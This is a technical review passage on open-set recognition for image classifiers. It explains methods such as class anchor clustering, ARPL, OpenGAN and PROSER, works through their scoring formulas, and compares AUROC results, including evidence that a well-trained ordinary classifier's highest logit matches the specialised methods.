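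Neal and colleagues start from a real image and look for the smallest change that would take it out of every known class. They call the results counterfactual images. An encoder E turns the image x into a code, and a generator G turns codes back into images. The method searches for the code z that minimises

‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σ e^(logit of class i for G(z)))

The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second is small only when all the logits are low, and it equals the negative log of the probability of an "unknown" class with a fixed logit of zero. For a clear image of a horse with logits of 9, 6 and 6, the second term is about 9.1. For an image with logits of −2, −2 and −2, it is about 0.3, and the "unknown" class has a probability of 0.71. The second image therefore has the lower total as long as the squared distance between the two codes is less than about 8.8.

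Neal and colleagues made 6,400 such images for each experiment and trained a new classifier with them as an extra class. Their rejection score compared the probability of the extra class with the highest probability of any known class. Compared with a softmax threshold, this raised AUROC from 0.886 to 0.910 on SVHN and from 0.677 to 0.699 on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 gain is smaller than the standard deviation across splits (0.038). Closed-set accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose by two points, so the generated images may have helped partly by improving the classifier overall.

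The search treats images as unknown when the original classifier gives them low logits, but the most troublesome unknown inputs, such as zebras, get high ones. Training on the generated images can tighten the boundary around horses, but nothing directs the search towards the confident mistakes that most need correcting. ARPL, which learns what each class is not, also generates images, but designs them to confuse the classifier.

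### OpenGAN and the value of real unknown images

A GAN's discriminator learns to separate known data from the generator's output, so its score could in principle be used to reject unknowns. Earlier researchers had found that this worked poorly. Kong and Ramanan explain that as the generator improves, its output becomes indistinguishable from known data, and the discriminator can no longer learn anything useful. The best discriminator appears before that, but researchers can't find it by looking at the training error or by taking the last saved version of the network.

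OpenGAN finds this point by testing saved versions on real images of unknown classes. It also works on a classifier's feature vectors instead of pixels. Its discriminator D outputs the probability that an input is known, and training adjusts it to maximise

average log D(known) + λ₁ × average log(1 − D(real unknown)) + λ₂ × average log(1 − D(generated))

while the generator tries to make the last term small. A variant called OpenGAN-0 sets λ₁ to zero, so it trains on no real unknown examples but still uses them to choose the discriminator. Kong and Ramanan list these AUROCs on the standard benchmarks:

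| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.977 | 0.886 | 0.757 | 0.577 |
| G-OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.896 | 0.675 | 0.580 |
| Counterfactual images | 0.988 | 0.910 | 0.699 | 0.586 |
| CROSR | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.883 | 0.589 |
| C2AE | 0.989 | 0.922 | 0.895 | 0.748 |
| OpenHybrid | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.793 |
| OpenGAN-0 on pixels | 0.987 | 0.881 | 0.971 | 0.795 |
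| OpenGAN-0 on features | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.907 |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the five above them, whose figures come from earlier papers. Kong and Ramanan say they used the same validation set to choose the discriminator and to report its AUROC. Using the same images to pick the best of many saved versions and to score it makes the result look better than it would on new unknown classes. The networks also differ, and the ordinary classifier that Vaze and colleagues trained reached 0.83 on TinyImageNet without a generative model.

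Their test with all of TinyImageNet as the known data is fairer, because they could choose the discriminator with one outside dataset and test it on another. OpenGAN-0 on features averaged an AUROC of 0.98 over the 12 such combinations, while a simple classifier trained to separate TinyImageNet features from those of the first outside dataset averaged 0.89. When the same kind of classifier was trained on pixels, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, it had an AUROC of 0.999 on other CIFAR-10 images but 0.10 on handwritten digits, so it nearly always rated the digits as more familiar than images from the known classes. Generated examples evidently helped the discriminator handle new kinds of unknown input, though digits and street scenes are easier to tell from TinyImageNet photographs than a new animal species would be.

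In a harder test, the known classes were 19 kinds of object and surface in street photographs, and the unknown inputs were pixels from other things in the same scenes, such as pushchairs. OpenGAN-0 applied to features had an AUROC of 0.709, slightly below the 0.721 for softmax probability. A simple classifier trained on real unknown pixels reached 0.861, and adding generated features to its training raised this to 0.885. With real unknown pixels from about ten photographs, OpenGAN-0 beat the simple classifier, but with 50 photographs the simple classifier did better.

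## Can training leave room in the feature space for unknown classes?

Researchers can also improve rejection by changing the training loss so that the known classes take up less of the feature space, which should leave room for unknown inputs. This approach doesn't require making stand-ins for the unknown classes.

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. This loss rewards a network for separating the known classes but not for keeping each one compact. A horse with logits of 9, 6 and 6 and another with logits of 3, 0 and 0 both have a loss of 0.095, so horses can spread out between those points and beyond without raising the loss. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, point out that OpenMax and similar methods measure distances to a class mean even though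 ordinary training does not guarantee that the class clusters around it. When they trained a network on trains, buses and bicycles, the three classes formed large, crowded clusters that were hard to tell apart from bears and possums.

Ordinary training leaves some room near the origin. Vaze and colleagues tracked the length of the feature vectors while a network learned six CIFAR-10 classes. Images from known and unknown classes started with vectors of similar length, but the vectors for known classes grew much longer. A longer vector lowers the loss on an image the network already labels correctly, while a shorter one limits the loss on a difficult image. Unknown images apparently behave like difficult ones, so their vectors stay shorter.

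### Pulling each class towards a point

A prototype is a point that represents a class. Training pulls the class's examples towards it, and the system later rejects inputs that are too far from every prototype. Some methods learn the prototypes' positions, but class anchor clustering, by Miller and colleagues, fixes them in advance. Miller and colleagues call these fixed prototypes anchors. The network has one logit per known class, so an image's logits are the coordinates of a point. Each class's anchor lies on its own axis, 10 units from the origin. With only two classes, horse and cat, the anchors are (10, 0) and (0, 10).

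For a training image of class y, the loss is

log(1 + Σ e^(d_y − d_j)) + 0.1 × d_y

where d_j is the distance from the image's logits to the anchor of class j, and the sum covers every class except y. The logarithm is a comparison term, which is small when the image is much closer to its own anchor than to the others. The rest is an anchor term, which grows with the distance to the correct anchor.

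A horse image with logits of 8 and 1 is 2.2 from the horse anchor and 12.0 from the cat anchor. Its comparison term is 0.00006 and its anchor term is 0.22. A horse image with logits of 30 and 0 is 20 from the horse anchor and 31.6 from the cat anchor. Its comparison term is even smaller, at 0.00001, and would do almost nothing on its own to pull the image back toward the horse anchor. The anchor term rises to 2.0, which is large enough to pull it back.

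After training, Miller and colleagues move each anchor to the average position of the correctly classified images in its class. For a new input, they then compute a score for each class:

d_j × (1 − e^(−d_j) ÷ Σ e^(−d_k))

where the sum covers all known classes. A low score means a good match, the reverse of a rejection score as used so far. The system chooses the class with the lowest score, and rejects the input if even that score is above a threshold. With the anchors left at (10, 0) and (0, 10), three inputs might score as follows:

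| Input | Logits | Distance to horse anchor | Distance to cat anchor | Score for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 8, 1 | 2.2 | 12.0 | 0.0001 |
| Zebra | 4, 3 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Distant input | 30, 0 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 0.0002 |

A threshold of 0.01 rejects the zebra but accepts the distant input, which is three times as far from the horse anchor as the zebra is. The distant input's score is low because it is much closer to the horse anchor than to the cat anchor. The score eventually rises in every direction, so the accepted region is bounded, but along the horse axis it extends to a logit of about 275.

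On TinyImageNet, class anchor clustering reached an AUROC of 76.0, compared with 60.8 for the best earlier method that Miller and colleagues listed, and closed-set accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary training. However, known and unknown images were still far from separate. Miller and colleagues measured how much their distances overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions), and the new loss reduced the overlap on TinyImageNet only from 0.98 to 0.91.

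Fixing the anchors gave slightly better results than learning them on four of the six standard benchmarks, and roughly halved the number of training passes through the data. Miller and colleagues suggest that when images within a class vary a lot, each small batch gives a noisy estimate of where the class's centre should be.

### Pushing each class away from its opposite

*Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) gives each known class a reciprocal point, the opposite of a prototype, which stands for everything outside the class. Training pushes the class's examples away from this point. If the known classes are horse, cat and dog, an unknown animal is none of these, so it should lie fairly close to all three reciprocal points.

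Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, developed this into ARPL. For a feature vector z with m entries and a reciprocal point P, they define the distance as

d(z, P) = ‖z − P‖² ÷ m − z · P

The first part is the squared straight-line distance divided by m. The second is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Chen and colleagues describe it as a measure of angle, although it also depends on the vectors' lengths. The result can be negative, so it is not strictly a distance.

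Let d be the distance in feature space between an input and a reciprocal point. The probability of a class is e^d for that class's reciprocal point, divided by the sum of e^d over all the reciprocal points. The system therefore chooses the class whose reciprocal point is farthest from the input and uses that distance as the rejection score.

Suppose there are two features, and the reciprocal points are (−1, 0) for "horse" and (1, 0) for "cat". A horse at (4, 0) has a distance of 12.5 + 4 = 16.5 from the horse point and 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 from the cat point, so the system labels it a horse. A zebra at (1, 1) has distances of 3.5 and −0.5. It still gets a probability of 0.98 for "horse", but its rejection score is 3.5, compared with 16.5 for the horse.

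Expanding the square gives a term, ‖z‖² ÷ m, that is the same for every class and so doesn't affect the probabilities. The remaining terms are the ones an ordinary linear layer would compute. The rejection score keeps ‖z‖² ÷ m, so it partly measures the length of the feature vector. That term contributes 8 of the horse's score of 16.5 and 1 of the zebra's 3.5.

With this loss alone, training could push the known classes outwards without limit. ARPL therefore adds a margin term to the loss:

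0.1 × max(‖z − P‖² ÷ m − R, 0)

where P is the reciprocal point of the image's own class and R is a limit that the network learns. If R is 10, the horse at (4, 0) exceeds it by 2.5 and pays a penalty of 0.25. The known classes should end up around the edge of a bounded region, with unknown inputs in the middle.

Chen and colleagues argue that this also limits open space. If a cat lay more than R from the horse point, it would be farther from that point than from the cat point, because the margin term keeps it within R of the cat point. The system would then label it a horse, which would raise the classification loss. Every known example should therefore lie within R of every reciprocal point when both losses are at their minimum.

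The proof has a gap because the margin uses only the straight-line part of the distance, while the classification rule uses both parts, and the two measures can rank reciprocal points differently. The proof also covers only training examples from known classes, so it doesn't restrict where the network maps an unknown input such as a zebra. ARPL instead relies on the tendency of unfamiliar inputs to have short feature vectors. In a test with handwritten digits as the known classes, this was enough to clearly separate the scores, which ranged from about 1 to 13.5 for unknown inputs and from 14 to 17 for digits. Some characters from a Japanese script that looked like digits still got high scores.

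### Samples made to confuse the classifier

An extended version of ARPL trains a generator alongside the classifier. The generator is trained to produce images that look real to a discriminator and whose features are equally far from all the reciprocal points, so that no known class scores higher than another. Chen and colleagues call these images confusing samples. The classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives one.

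Generated images, or confusing samples, have different statistics from real ones, and mixing the two disturbed training. Chen and colleagues normalised generated and real images separately inside the network, and followed each update on generated images with another on real ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown data, plain ARPL had an AUROC of 93.2. Adding confusing samples with shared normalisation lowered it to 90.9, while the full procedure raised it to 96.6. The gain was much smaller, from 89.7 to 90.3, when the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 more closely.

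Confusing samples also increase training time and memory use. Vaze and colleagues needed 7.5 hours to train on one TinyImageNet split with them, versus 2.5 hours for an ordinary classifier. On the larger images of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, a 12-gigabyte graphics card could process only two images at a time. A week of training with the samples on four larger cards gave slightly worse results than ARPL without them.

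These are the AUROCs that Chen and colleagues and Miller and colleagues originally reported on the standard benchmarks:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| Class anchor clustering | 99.1 | 94.1 | 80.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
| Reciprocal points, 2020 version | 98.9 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 68.8 |
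| ARPL | 99.6 | 96.3 | 90.1 | 96.5 | 94.3 | 76.2 |
| ARPL with confusing samples | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 |

The softmax figures come from earlier work and make the improvement look larger than it was. Chen and colleagues also trained their own softmax network, which had an area under the OSCR curve of 83.8 on CIFAR-10. That area cannot exceed the AUROC for the same scores, so the network's AUROC must have been at least 83.8, far above the 67.7 in the table. ARPL's area under the OSCR curve was 86.6, or 87.9 with confusing samples. Vaze and colleagues later matched ARPL using the highest logit of a well-trained ordinary classifier.

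### Angular margins and placeholders

Face recognition systems often compare feature vectors by angle. ArcFace, a loss for training such systems, adds a fixed margin to the angle between an image's features and the direction of its correct class. If a horse's features are 30° from the horse direction and 60° from the cat direction, an ordinary angular classifier already classifies it as a horse. With a margin of 30°, training treats the first angle as 60° too, so the two classes tie and the loss keeps pulling the features closer to the horse direction. Each class ends up in a narrower cone, with more empty space between cones. But comparing angles ignores the length of feature vectors, and short vectors help to reveal unknown inputs.

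Contrastive training works on pairs of images instead of class points, pulling the features of two images together if they share a class and pushing them apart if they do not. Sun and Dong list two open-set methods that use it, and the 2025 work on identifying drones by their radio signals also uses a contrastive loss.

*Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (Zhou, Ye and Zhan, 2021) introduces PROSER, which reserves a place for unknown classes in the classifier. It starts from a trained network and adds one or more extra outputs, called dummy classifiers. For each training image, the correct class should still have the highest logit, but a dummy should come second. To train this, PROSER removes the correct class from the outputs and rewards the network for choosing the dummy from the rest. If an image of a horse has a logit of 9 for horse and 6 for each of two other classes, the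 dummy's logit should settle between 6 and 9. The dummy's logit then acts as a threshold that varies by input, and the system rejects an input when that logit is the highest.

PROSER also trains the dummies on artificial examples. It takes two images from different classes, blends their features halfway through the network, and treats the blend as an example of an unknown class. Zhou and colleagues avoid blending the pixels because the mixture can resemble a third known class. Blending features takes almost no extra computation, unlike training a generator. Finally, they add a constant to the dummy output so that the system accepts 95% of a separate set of known images. This step needs no unknown examples.

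PROSER's AUROC was 89.1 on CIFAR-10 and 69.3 on TinyImageNet, and closed-set accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 points on the three datasets Zhou and colleagues checked. Its F-measure was 0.849, compared with 0.721 for CROSR, when all ten CIFAR-10 classes were known and the unknown inputs were cropped ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-100, the dummy outputs and the blended features each helped, and combining them worked best. But the blends lie between known classes, so they represent an animal that resembles both horses and cats better than they represent a zebra, which resembles only horses.

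### Shrinking the features of unfamiliar inputs

Engineers who have background images can use them to increase the difference in feature length between known and unknown classes. The objectosphere loss of Dhamija and colleagues penalises any feature length above zero on background images and any length below a set minimum on known images. It also trains the network to give each known class the same probability on background images. The two goals for background images are compatible because, if the final layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and so gives every class the same probability.

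With digits as the known classes and Latin letters as the background, ordinary training produced features with an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters. The objectosphere loss changed these averages to 77 and 2. When 1% of the Devanagari characters were accepted as digits, the network trained with this loss accepted and correctly labelled 97% of the digits, compared with 75% for a network with an "other" class.

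Multiplying the softmax probability by the feature length can help further. In the CIFAR-10 test with house numbers, the multiplied score beat both the plain objectosphere network and the "other" class at all four false positive rates. With one house number in 10,000 accepted, it correctly labelled 25.5% of known images, about five percentage points more than the "other" class did.

### A test on plankton

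In their plankton study, Kareinen and colleagues compared class anchor clustering, ArcFace and OpenMax on harder images than those in the standard benchmarks. Besides the zooplankton, they used 63,074 images of phytoplankton (the plant-like part of the plankton), with 40 known and 10 unknown classes in each test. For ArcFace, they compared each new image with 100 stored examples per class and gave it the label of the most similar one, or rejected it if none was similar enough.

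They also compared a single threshold for all classes with a separate one for each. To avoid tuning dozens of thresholds, they chose one percentage and set each class's threshold to accept that percentage of its images. The table gives the percentage of known images accepted with the right label, then the percentage of unknown images rejected, for versions built on the same kind of network.

| Images | Method | Single threshold | Per-class thresholds |
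|---|---|---|---|
| Zooplankton | Class anchor clustering | 96.1 / 75.9 | 96.0 / 73.5 |
| Zooplankton | ArcFace | 93.8 / 72.4 | 96.2 / 64.4 |
| Zooplankton | OpenMax | 94.6 / 64.8 | 93.8 / 71.2 |
| Phytoplankton | Class anchor clustering | 95.0 / 72.9 | 93.3 / 70.2 |
| Phytoplankton | ArcFace | 93.2 / 73.7 | 92.2 / 80.1 |
| Phytoplankton | OpenMax | 93.1 / 71.6 | 93.3 / 67.1 |

Class anchor clustering did best overall on zooplankton. On phytoplankton, whether it or ArcFace did better depended on the threshold. Per-class thresholds mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. With them, ArcFace accepted more known zooplankton but rejected fewer unknown ones, and the reverse happened on phytoplankton. Its F-measure changed by no more than 0.2 points in either case. Across different choices of unknown classes, the share of unknown phytoplankton rejected had a standard deviation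 of 5 to 10 points, which is large compared with most of the differences between methods. The share varied even more for zooplankton.

### Can a class be too compact?

Training a network to map all horses to nearly the same point encourages it to ignore whatever varies among horses, including coat colour and pattern. The network might then ignore stripes too, and so map a zebra to the horse anchor. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that placing the anchors at equal distances from one another may stop a network from learning meaningful features, for instance that horses are more like dogs than like trucks.

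Some results fit this objection. With four known classes, class anchor clustering had an AUROC of 87.7 on CIFAR+10, while a method that also trained its network to reconstruct images and recognise transformations of them reached 92.8. Miller and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of classes, which gives their loss too little information for the network to learn rich features. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier method with learned prototypes on ImageNet. Its closed-set accuracy was 63.0%, against 69.6% for softmax, so making the classes compact evidently lost some information about them.

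In the same test, though, the prototype method was better at rejection, with an AUROC of 56.0 against 48.2. Class anchor clustering kept its closed-set accuracy, and its largest gain was on TinyImageNet, where images within a class vary widely. Compactness can therefore help even when it discards some information. None of these experiments measured whether the lost features would have revealed an unknown class. Sun and Dong describe a possible compromise that gives each class several prototypes, so that a brown horse and a grey one need not share the same prototype.

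Making classes compact also doesn't help a classifier reject unknown inputs that land inside them. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of prototype and clustering methods in *Known Meets Unknown*. They instead add random noise to a trained network's weights and measure how much its average output changes. On data without overlapping classes, the outputs changed more for known inputs than for unknown ones, which separated the two groups well. When unknown classes resembled known ones, the changes overlapped too, so Zhao and colleagues had to add two more classifiers, trained partly on test inputs the system had already rejected.

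## Does a more accurate classifier reject unknown classes better?

Most of the methods described so far beat an ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold, but the ordinary classifier in those comparisons often had little training. Vaze and colleagues trained it properly and found that it matched the best specialised method. They also found that networks with higher closed-set accuracy generally had a higher AUROC. This wasn't guaranteed, because a stronger classifier might fit its features so closely to the known classes that it becomes worse at rejecting unknown ones.

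### How strong the link is

Vaze and colleagues first trained the same small convolutional network on the standard small benchmarks using three methods: an ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold, ARPL, and ARPL with confusing samples. The correlation between a method's average accuracy on a dataset and its average AUROC on that dataset was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect rising straight-line relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

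Part of this figure comes from combining datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are easy to reject, while TinyImageNet is hard for both tasks. The points would therefore slope upwards even if more accurate networks were no better at rejection within each dataset. Across the five TinyImageNet splits, the softmax classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points and its AUROC only 1.4, so the choice of known classes affected accuracy much more than rejection. The trend was also less clear at very high accuracies, where AUROC has little room to rise.

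Tests on a single dataset are more informative. Vaze and colleagues took networks already trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and tested them on the Easy and Hard unknown classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They found these correlations between accuracy and AUROC:

| Networks compared | Easy unknown classes | Hard unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Several architectures | 0.63 | 0.88 |
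| ResNets only | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Across architectures, a straight-line fit on accuracy accounts for about 40% of the variation in AUROC on the Easy classes and 77% on the Hard ones (these shares are the squared correlations). Among ResNets, a family of convolutional networks of similar design, it accounts for nearly all of the variation. Accuracy is therefore a good guide for choosing between versions of one design, but a rougher one across designs.

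The vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did not follow the trend on either set. It had an advantage because it was first trained on the larger version of ImageNet, which includes the classes later used as unknown. The final round of training used only the 1,000 known classes, but the network had already learned features from labelled images of the unknown ones. Any network pre-trained on a large collection of images may have the same advantage, since researchers can seldom be sure that the collection contained no "unknown" classes.

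### What the better training consisted of

The improvements were all standard techniques for ordinary image classification. The table shows their effect on TinyImageNet, with each row including the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, softmax probability as the score | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Highest logit as the score | 64.3 | 69.6 |
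| 200 passes, with a learning rate that falls smoothly | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random distortions of the training images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 passes, with the learning rate reset twice | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| A gradual increase in the learning rate at the start | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class below 1 and gives the remainder to the other classes. Vaze and colleagues tuned the strength of the distortions and the smoothing by accuracy on images of known classes held back from training, without using any images of unknown classes.

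Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93 across these set-ups, but their gains were not proportional. Moving to 200 passes with the new learning rate raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2. Label smoothing raised accuracy by only 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6, so it probably helped rejection in some way other than by raising accuracy. Smoothing was useful only on TinyImageNet, and the best setting on the other small benchmarks was no smoothing.

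The table also explains much of the apparent progress in earlier papers. They usually quote a softmax baseline AUROC of 57.7 for TinyImageNet, which comes from Neal and colleagues, whose code trained each network for only 30 passes. Vaze and colleagues' simplest version, with 100 passes, already reached 68.9. Their best result without combining networks was 83.0, so 11.2 of the 25.3 points gained came before any of the refinements in the table.

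### The highest logit as a rejection score

The maximum logit score is the highest logit, used without softmax to decide whether to reject an input. A zebra with logits of 2, 0 and 0 and a horse with logits of 8, 6 and 6 both get a softmax probability of 0.79 for "horse", but a threshold of 5 on the highest logit rejects the zebra and accepts the horse.

Vaze and colleagues connect this to the length of the feature vector. If the final layer has no constant terms, a class's logit is the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Images from unknown classes tend to have shorter feature vectors, which lowers their logits. Softmax loses part of this information because it discards the overall level of the logits.

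In a test on CIFAR-10, even the length of the feature vector alone worked well as a rejection score, though it doesn't refer to any class. Across the six small benchmarks, improved training raised the average AUROC of softmax probability from 79.0 to 92.8. Using the highest logit instead, with the same training, raised the average to 94.6, so the change of score contributed much less than the change in training.

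### Retraining the competition

A fair comparison gives the specialised methods the same improved training. Vaze and colleagues did this for ARPL with confusing samples and for the counterfactual images of Neal and colleagues, with these AUROCs:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability, earlier figures | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
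| Softmax probability, improved training | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Highest logit, improved training | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Counterfactual images, improved training | 98.5 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 62.6 |
| ARPL with confusing samples, improved training | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 |

The highest logit and the retrained ARPL differ by 0.03 points on average. The new training improved ARPL by 4.3 points on TinyImageNet, but its advantage over an ordinary classifier disappeared.

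Better training did not help every method equally. The counterfactual method gained 17.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 4.0 on TinyImageNet, where it stayed far behind the ordinary classifier. Vaze and colleagues had improved the training of only its final classifier, not the network that generates its images. When they retrained OpenHybrid, it fell well short of its published results, probably because its inventors had used about ten times as many training passes and much larger batches. OpenHybrid's published score of 95.0 on CIFAR-10 is higher than any in the table.

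On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which has larger images, scoring by an ordinary classifier's highest logit gave an AUROC about 4 to 5 points higher than a retrained ARPL on birds and aircraft, but about 1 point lower on ImageNet. The ordinary classifier's AUROC on the harder birds was still only 79.3, which means it ranked the unknown bird above the known one in about one in five pairs.

### Two explanations

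Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a top probability of 0.8. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the classifier reports the true probabilities. A network that minimized this loss with unlimited data would therefore be perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that networks with fewer test errors are closer to this ideal. They argue that such networks should also be better at rejection if low probability is a sign of an unknown class.

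However, calibration is defined only for images from known classes. Suppose a classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses gives a probability of 0.9 to its labels for 1,000 pictures of those animals, and 900 of the labels are correct. It is perfectly calibrated on those pictures, even if it also gives 0.9 to its labels for 200 pictures of zebras. With the zebras included, it is right on 900 of 1,200 pictures, or 75%. Calibration on known classes is therefore not enough reason to expect low probabilities for zebras.

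Calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking either. A classifier that gives every image a probability of 0.8 and labels 80% of the known images correctly is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50 because all its scores are tied. The argument also concerns probabilities, so it can't explain why the highest logit, which is not a probability, did better.

Dietterich and Guyer proposed a different explanation in 2022, the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that a network rejects a zebra because the image lacks features learned from the known classes, not because the network detects anything new. Training produces features that respond to whatever helps tell cats, dogs and horses apart. An image that contains little of this produces weak responses, which result in a feature vector of small magnitude and low logits. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023)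 accordingly describes the highest softmax probability as a "familiarity score".

Higher accuracy may help because a better-trained network has stronger and more reliable features for the known classes. Known images then score higher, while images that lack those features still score low. This account fits the measurements by Vaze and colleagues, in which feature lengths grew much more during training for known images than for unknown ones.

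The familiarity hypothesis also predicts particular failures. A classifier trained on horses but not zebras could accept a zebra as a horse, because a zebra has most of a horse's features and its stripes make no difference unless some feature responds to them and lowers the score. A picture of a zebra beside a horse should also be accepted, because the horse supplies all the familiar features. A horse mostly hidden behind a fence could be rejected because too few of its features are visible. A more accurate network would not necessarily avoid any of these mistakes, and it might be more confident that the zebra is a horse.

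### Better features and confident mistakes

Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of confident mistake on unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. They used the aircraft part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark to compare two encoders, networks that turn an image into a feature vector. One was ResNet50 and the other was DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. With a softmax threshold, switching from ResNet50 to DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft accepted and correctly labelled from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the high-confidence false acceptance rate from 48% to 87%.

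That rate is calculated as follows:

high-confidence false acceptance rate = unknown images with a top probability of at least 0.9 that the system accepts ÷ all unknown images with a top probability of at least 0.9

High-confidence mistakes are the ones a person is least likely to catch, for example when a screening system sends only low-confidence cases for review. On the bird images, a DINOv2 classifier with a softmax threshold accepted 16% of all unknown images but 44% of the high-confidence ones.

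The percentage of high-confidence unknown images that the system accepts is hard to compare between encoders because each encoder produces its own set of high-confidence images. Suppose one encoder gives 400 unknown images a probability of at least 0.9 and the system accepts 200 of them, a rate of 50%. If a second encoder gives only 100 unknown images a probability that high and the system accepts 87, the rate is 87%, even though the system accepts fewer of these images in total.

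The rate also depends on the threshold. When softmax probability is also the rejection score, any threshold of 0.9 or lower accepts every high-confidence image, so the rate is 100%. Rates of 48% and 87% imply thresholds above 0.9, which may be why the ResNet50 system accepted so few known aircraft. Chen and colleagues do not give the share of known aircraft it rejected, so one system may have been much stricter than the other.

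Their aircraft result is also consistent with the link between accuracy and AUROC. They kept both encoders fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. Their other results imply that the DINOv2 classifier's closed-set accuracy was between 72% and 78%, and its AUROC was 56.5 with the highest logit as the score. Vaze and colleagues had trained an entire ResNet50 on the same known aircraft. Its AUROC averages about 86 over the same unknown classes, and its OSCR area shows that its closed-set accuracy was at least 86.8%. The more accurate classifier was much better at rejection, despite using the older encoder. An encoder that is stronger in general does not always give a more accurate classifier for a specialised task.

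With DINOv2 features, the highest logit was a better score than softmax probability on Hard ImageNet classes (AUROC 89.9 against 84.6), but a worse one on birds (83.6 against 85.2) and aircraft (56.5 against 64.8).

### Asking whether the predicted class fits

Chen and colleagues' own method, EGUR-A, starts from the class that the classifier predicts and tests whether the image belongs in it. If the prediction is "horse", the method makes four checks against the training images:

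1. The image must be close enough to its nearest horses, with a distance limit set separately for each class.
2. It must be clearly closer to those horses than to images of any other class.
3. Enough of its nearest neighbours must be horses.
4. It must be closer to the average horse than to the average of any other class.

Each check gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the method subtracts the lowest from 1 to get a local risk. If the strengths are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7, the local risk is 0.9, so three good results cannot make up for one failure. A fifth measure, the residual risk, is how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which known images vary. The final risk is a weighted average of the local and residual risks. If the local risk has a weight of 0.6 and the residual risk is 0.3, the final risk is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The system rejects the image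 if the final risk is above a threshold. The method sets the weight and the threshold using only known images.

The table compares high-confidence false acceptance rates when all methods use the same DINOv2 features and reject the same share of known images. ViM is an earlier score that also uses the residual.

| Images | Known images rejected | Softmax probability | Highest logit | ViM | EGUR-A |
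|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 47% | 10% | 7% |
| ImageNet, Hard classes | 24% | 85% | 45% | 36% | 34% |

EGUR-A had the lowest rate in every row, but its lead over ViM was small on aircraft and ImageNet, where ViM accepted slightly fewer unknown images overall. On aircraft, this level of safety meant rejecting 70% of the known images and correctly labelling only 27%. EGUR-A still compares a single number with a threshold, although that number now depends on the predicted class. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EGUR-A cannot reject an unknown image whose features fully overlap with those of a known class. Rejecting such an image requires changing the encoder.

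### Tests beyond the usual benchmarks

Wrocław, in Poland, has hundreds of small bronze dwarf statues, many of them nearly identical. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026) used 1,691 photographs of 306 of these statues to compare encoders not trained on the task. The system identified the statue in each photograph by finding the most similar photograph in the rest of the collection. To make a statue unknown, Kargın removed all its other photographs. One rejection score was the similarity of the best match, and another was its margin over the best match from a different statue. The table gives percentages, with thresholds set to accept 90% of the photographs of known statues.

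| Encoder | Statue named correctly | Unknown accepted, by similarity | Unknown accepted, by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.9 | 67.4 | 59.1 |
| DINOv2 | 93.1 | 38.3 | 19.6 |
| DINOv3 | 94.4 | 21.6 | 7.7 |

CLIP was trained to match images with text, and DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2. Across the study's 13 encoders, the correlation between accuracy and the margin's AUROC is about 0.997, or 0.97 without the three weakest. There were exceptions, such as the original DINO, which was slightly less accurate than DINOv2 but better at rejection.

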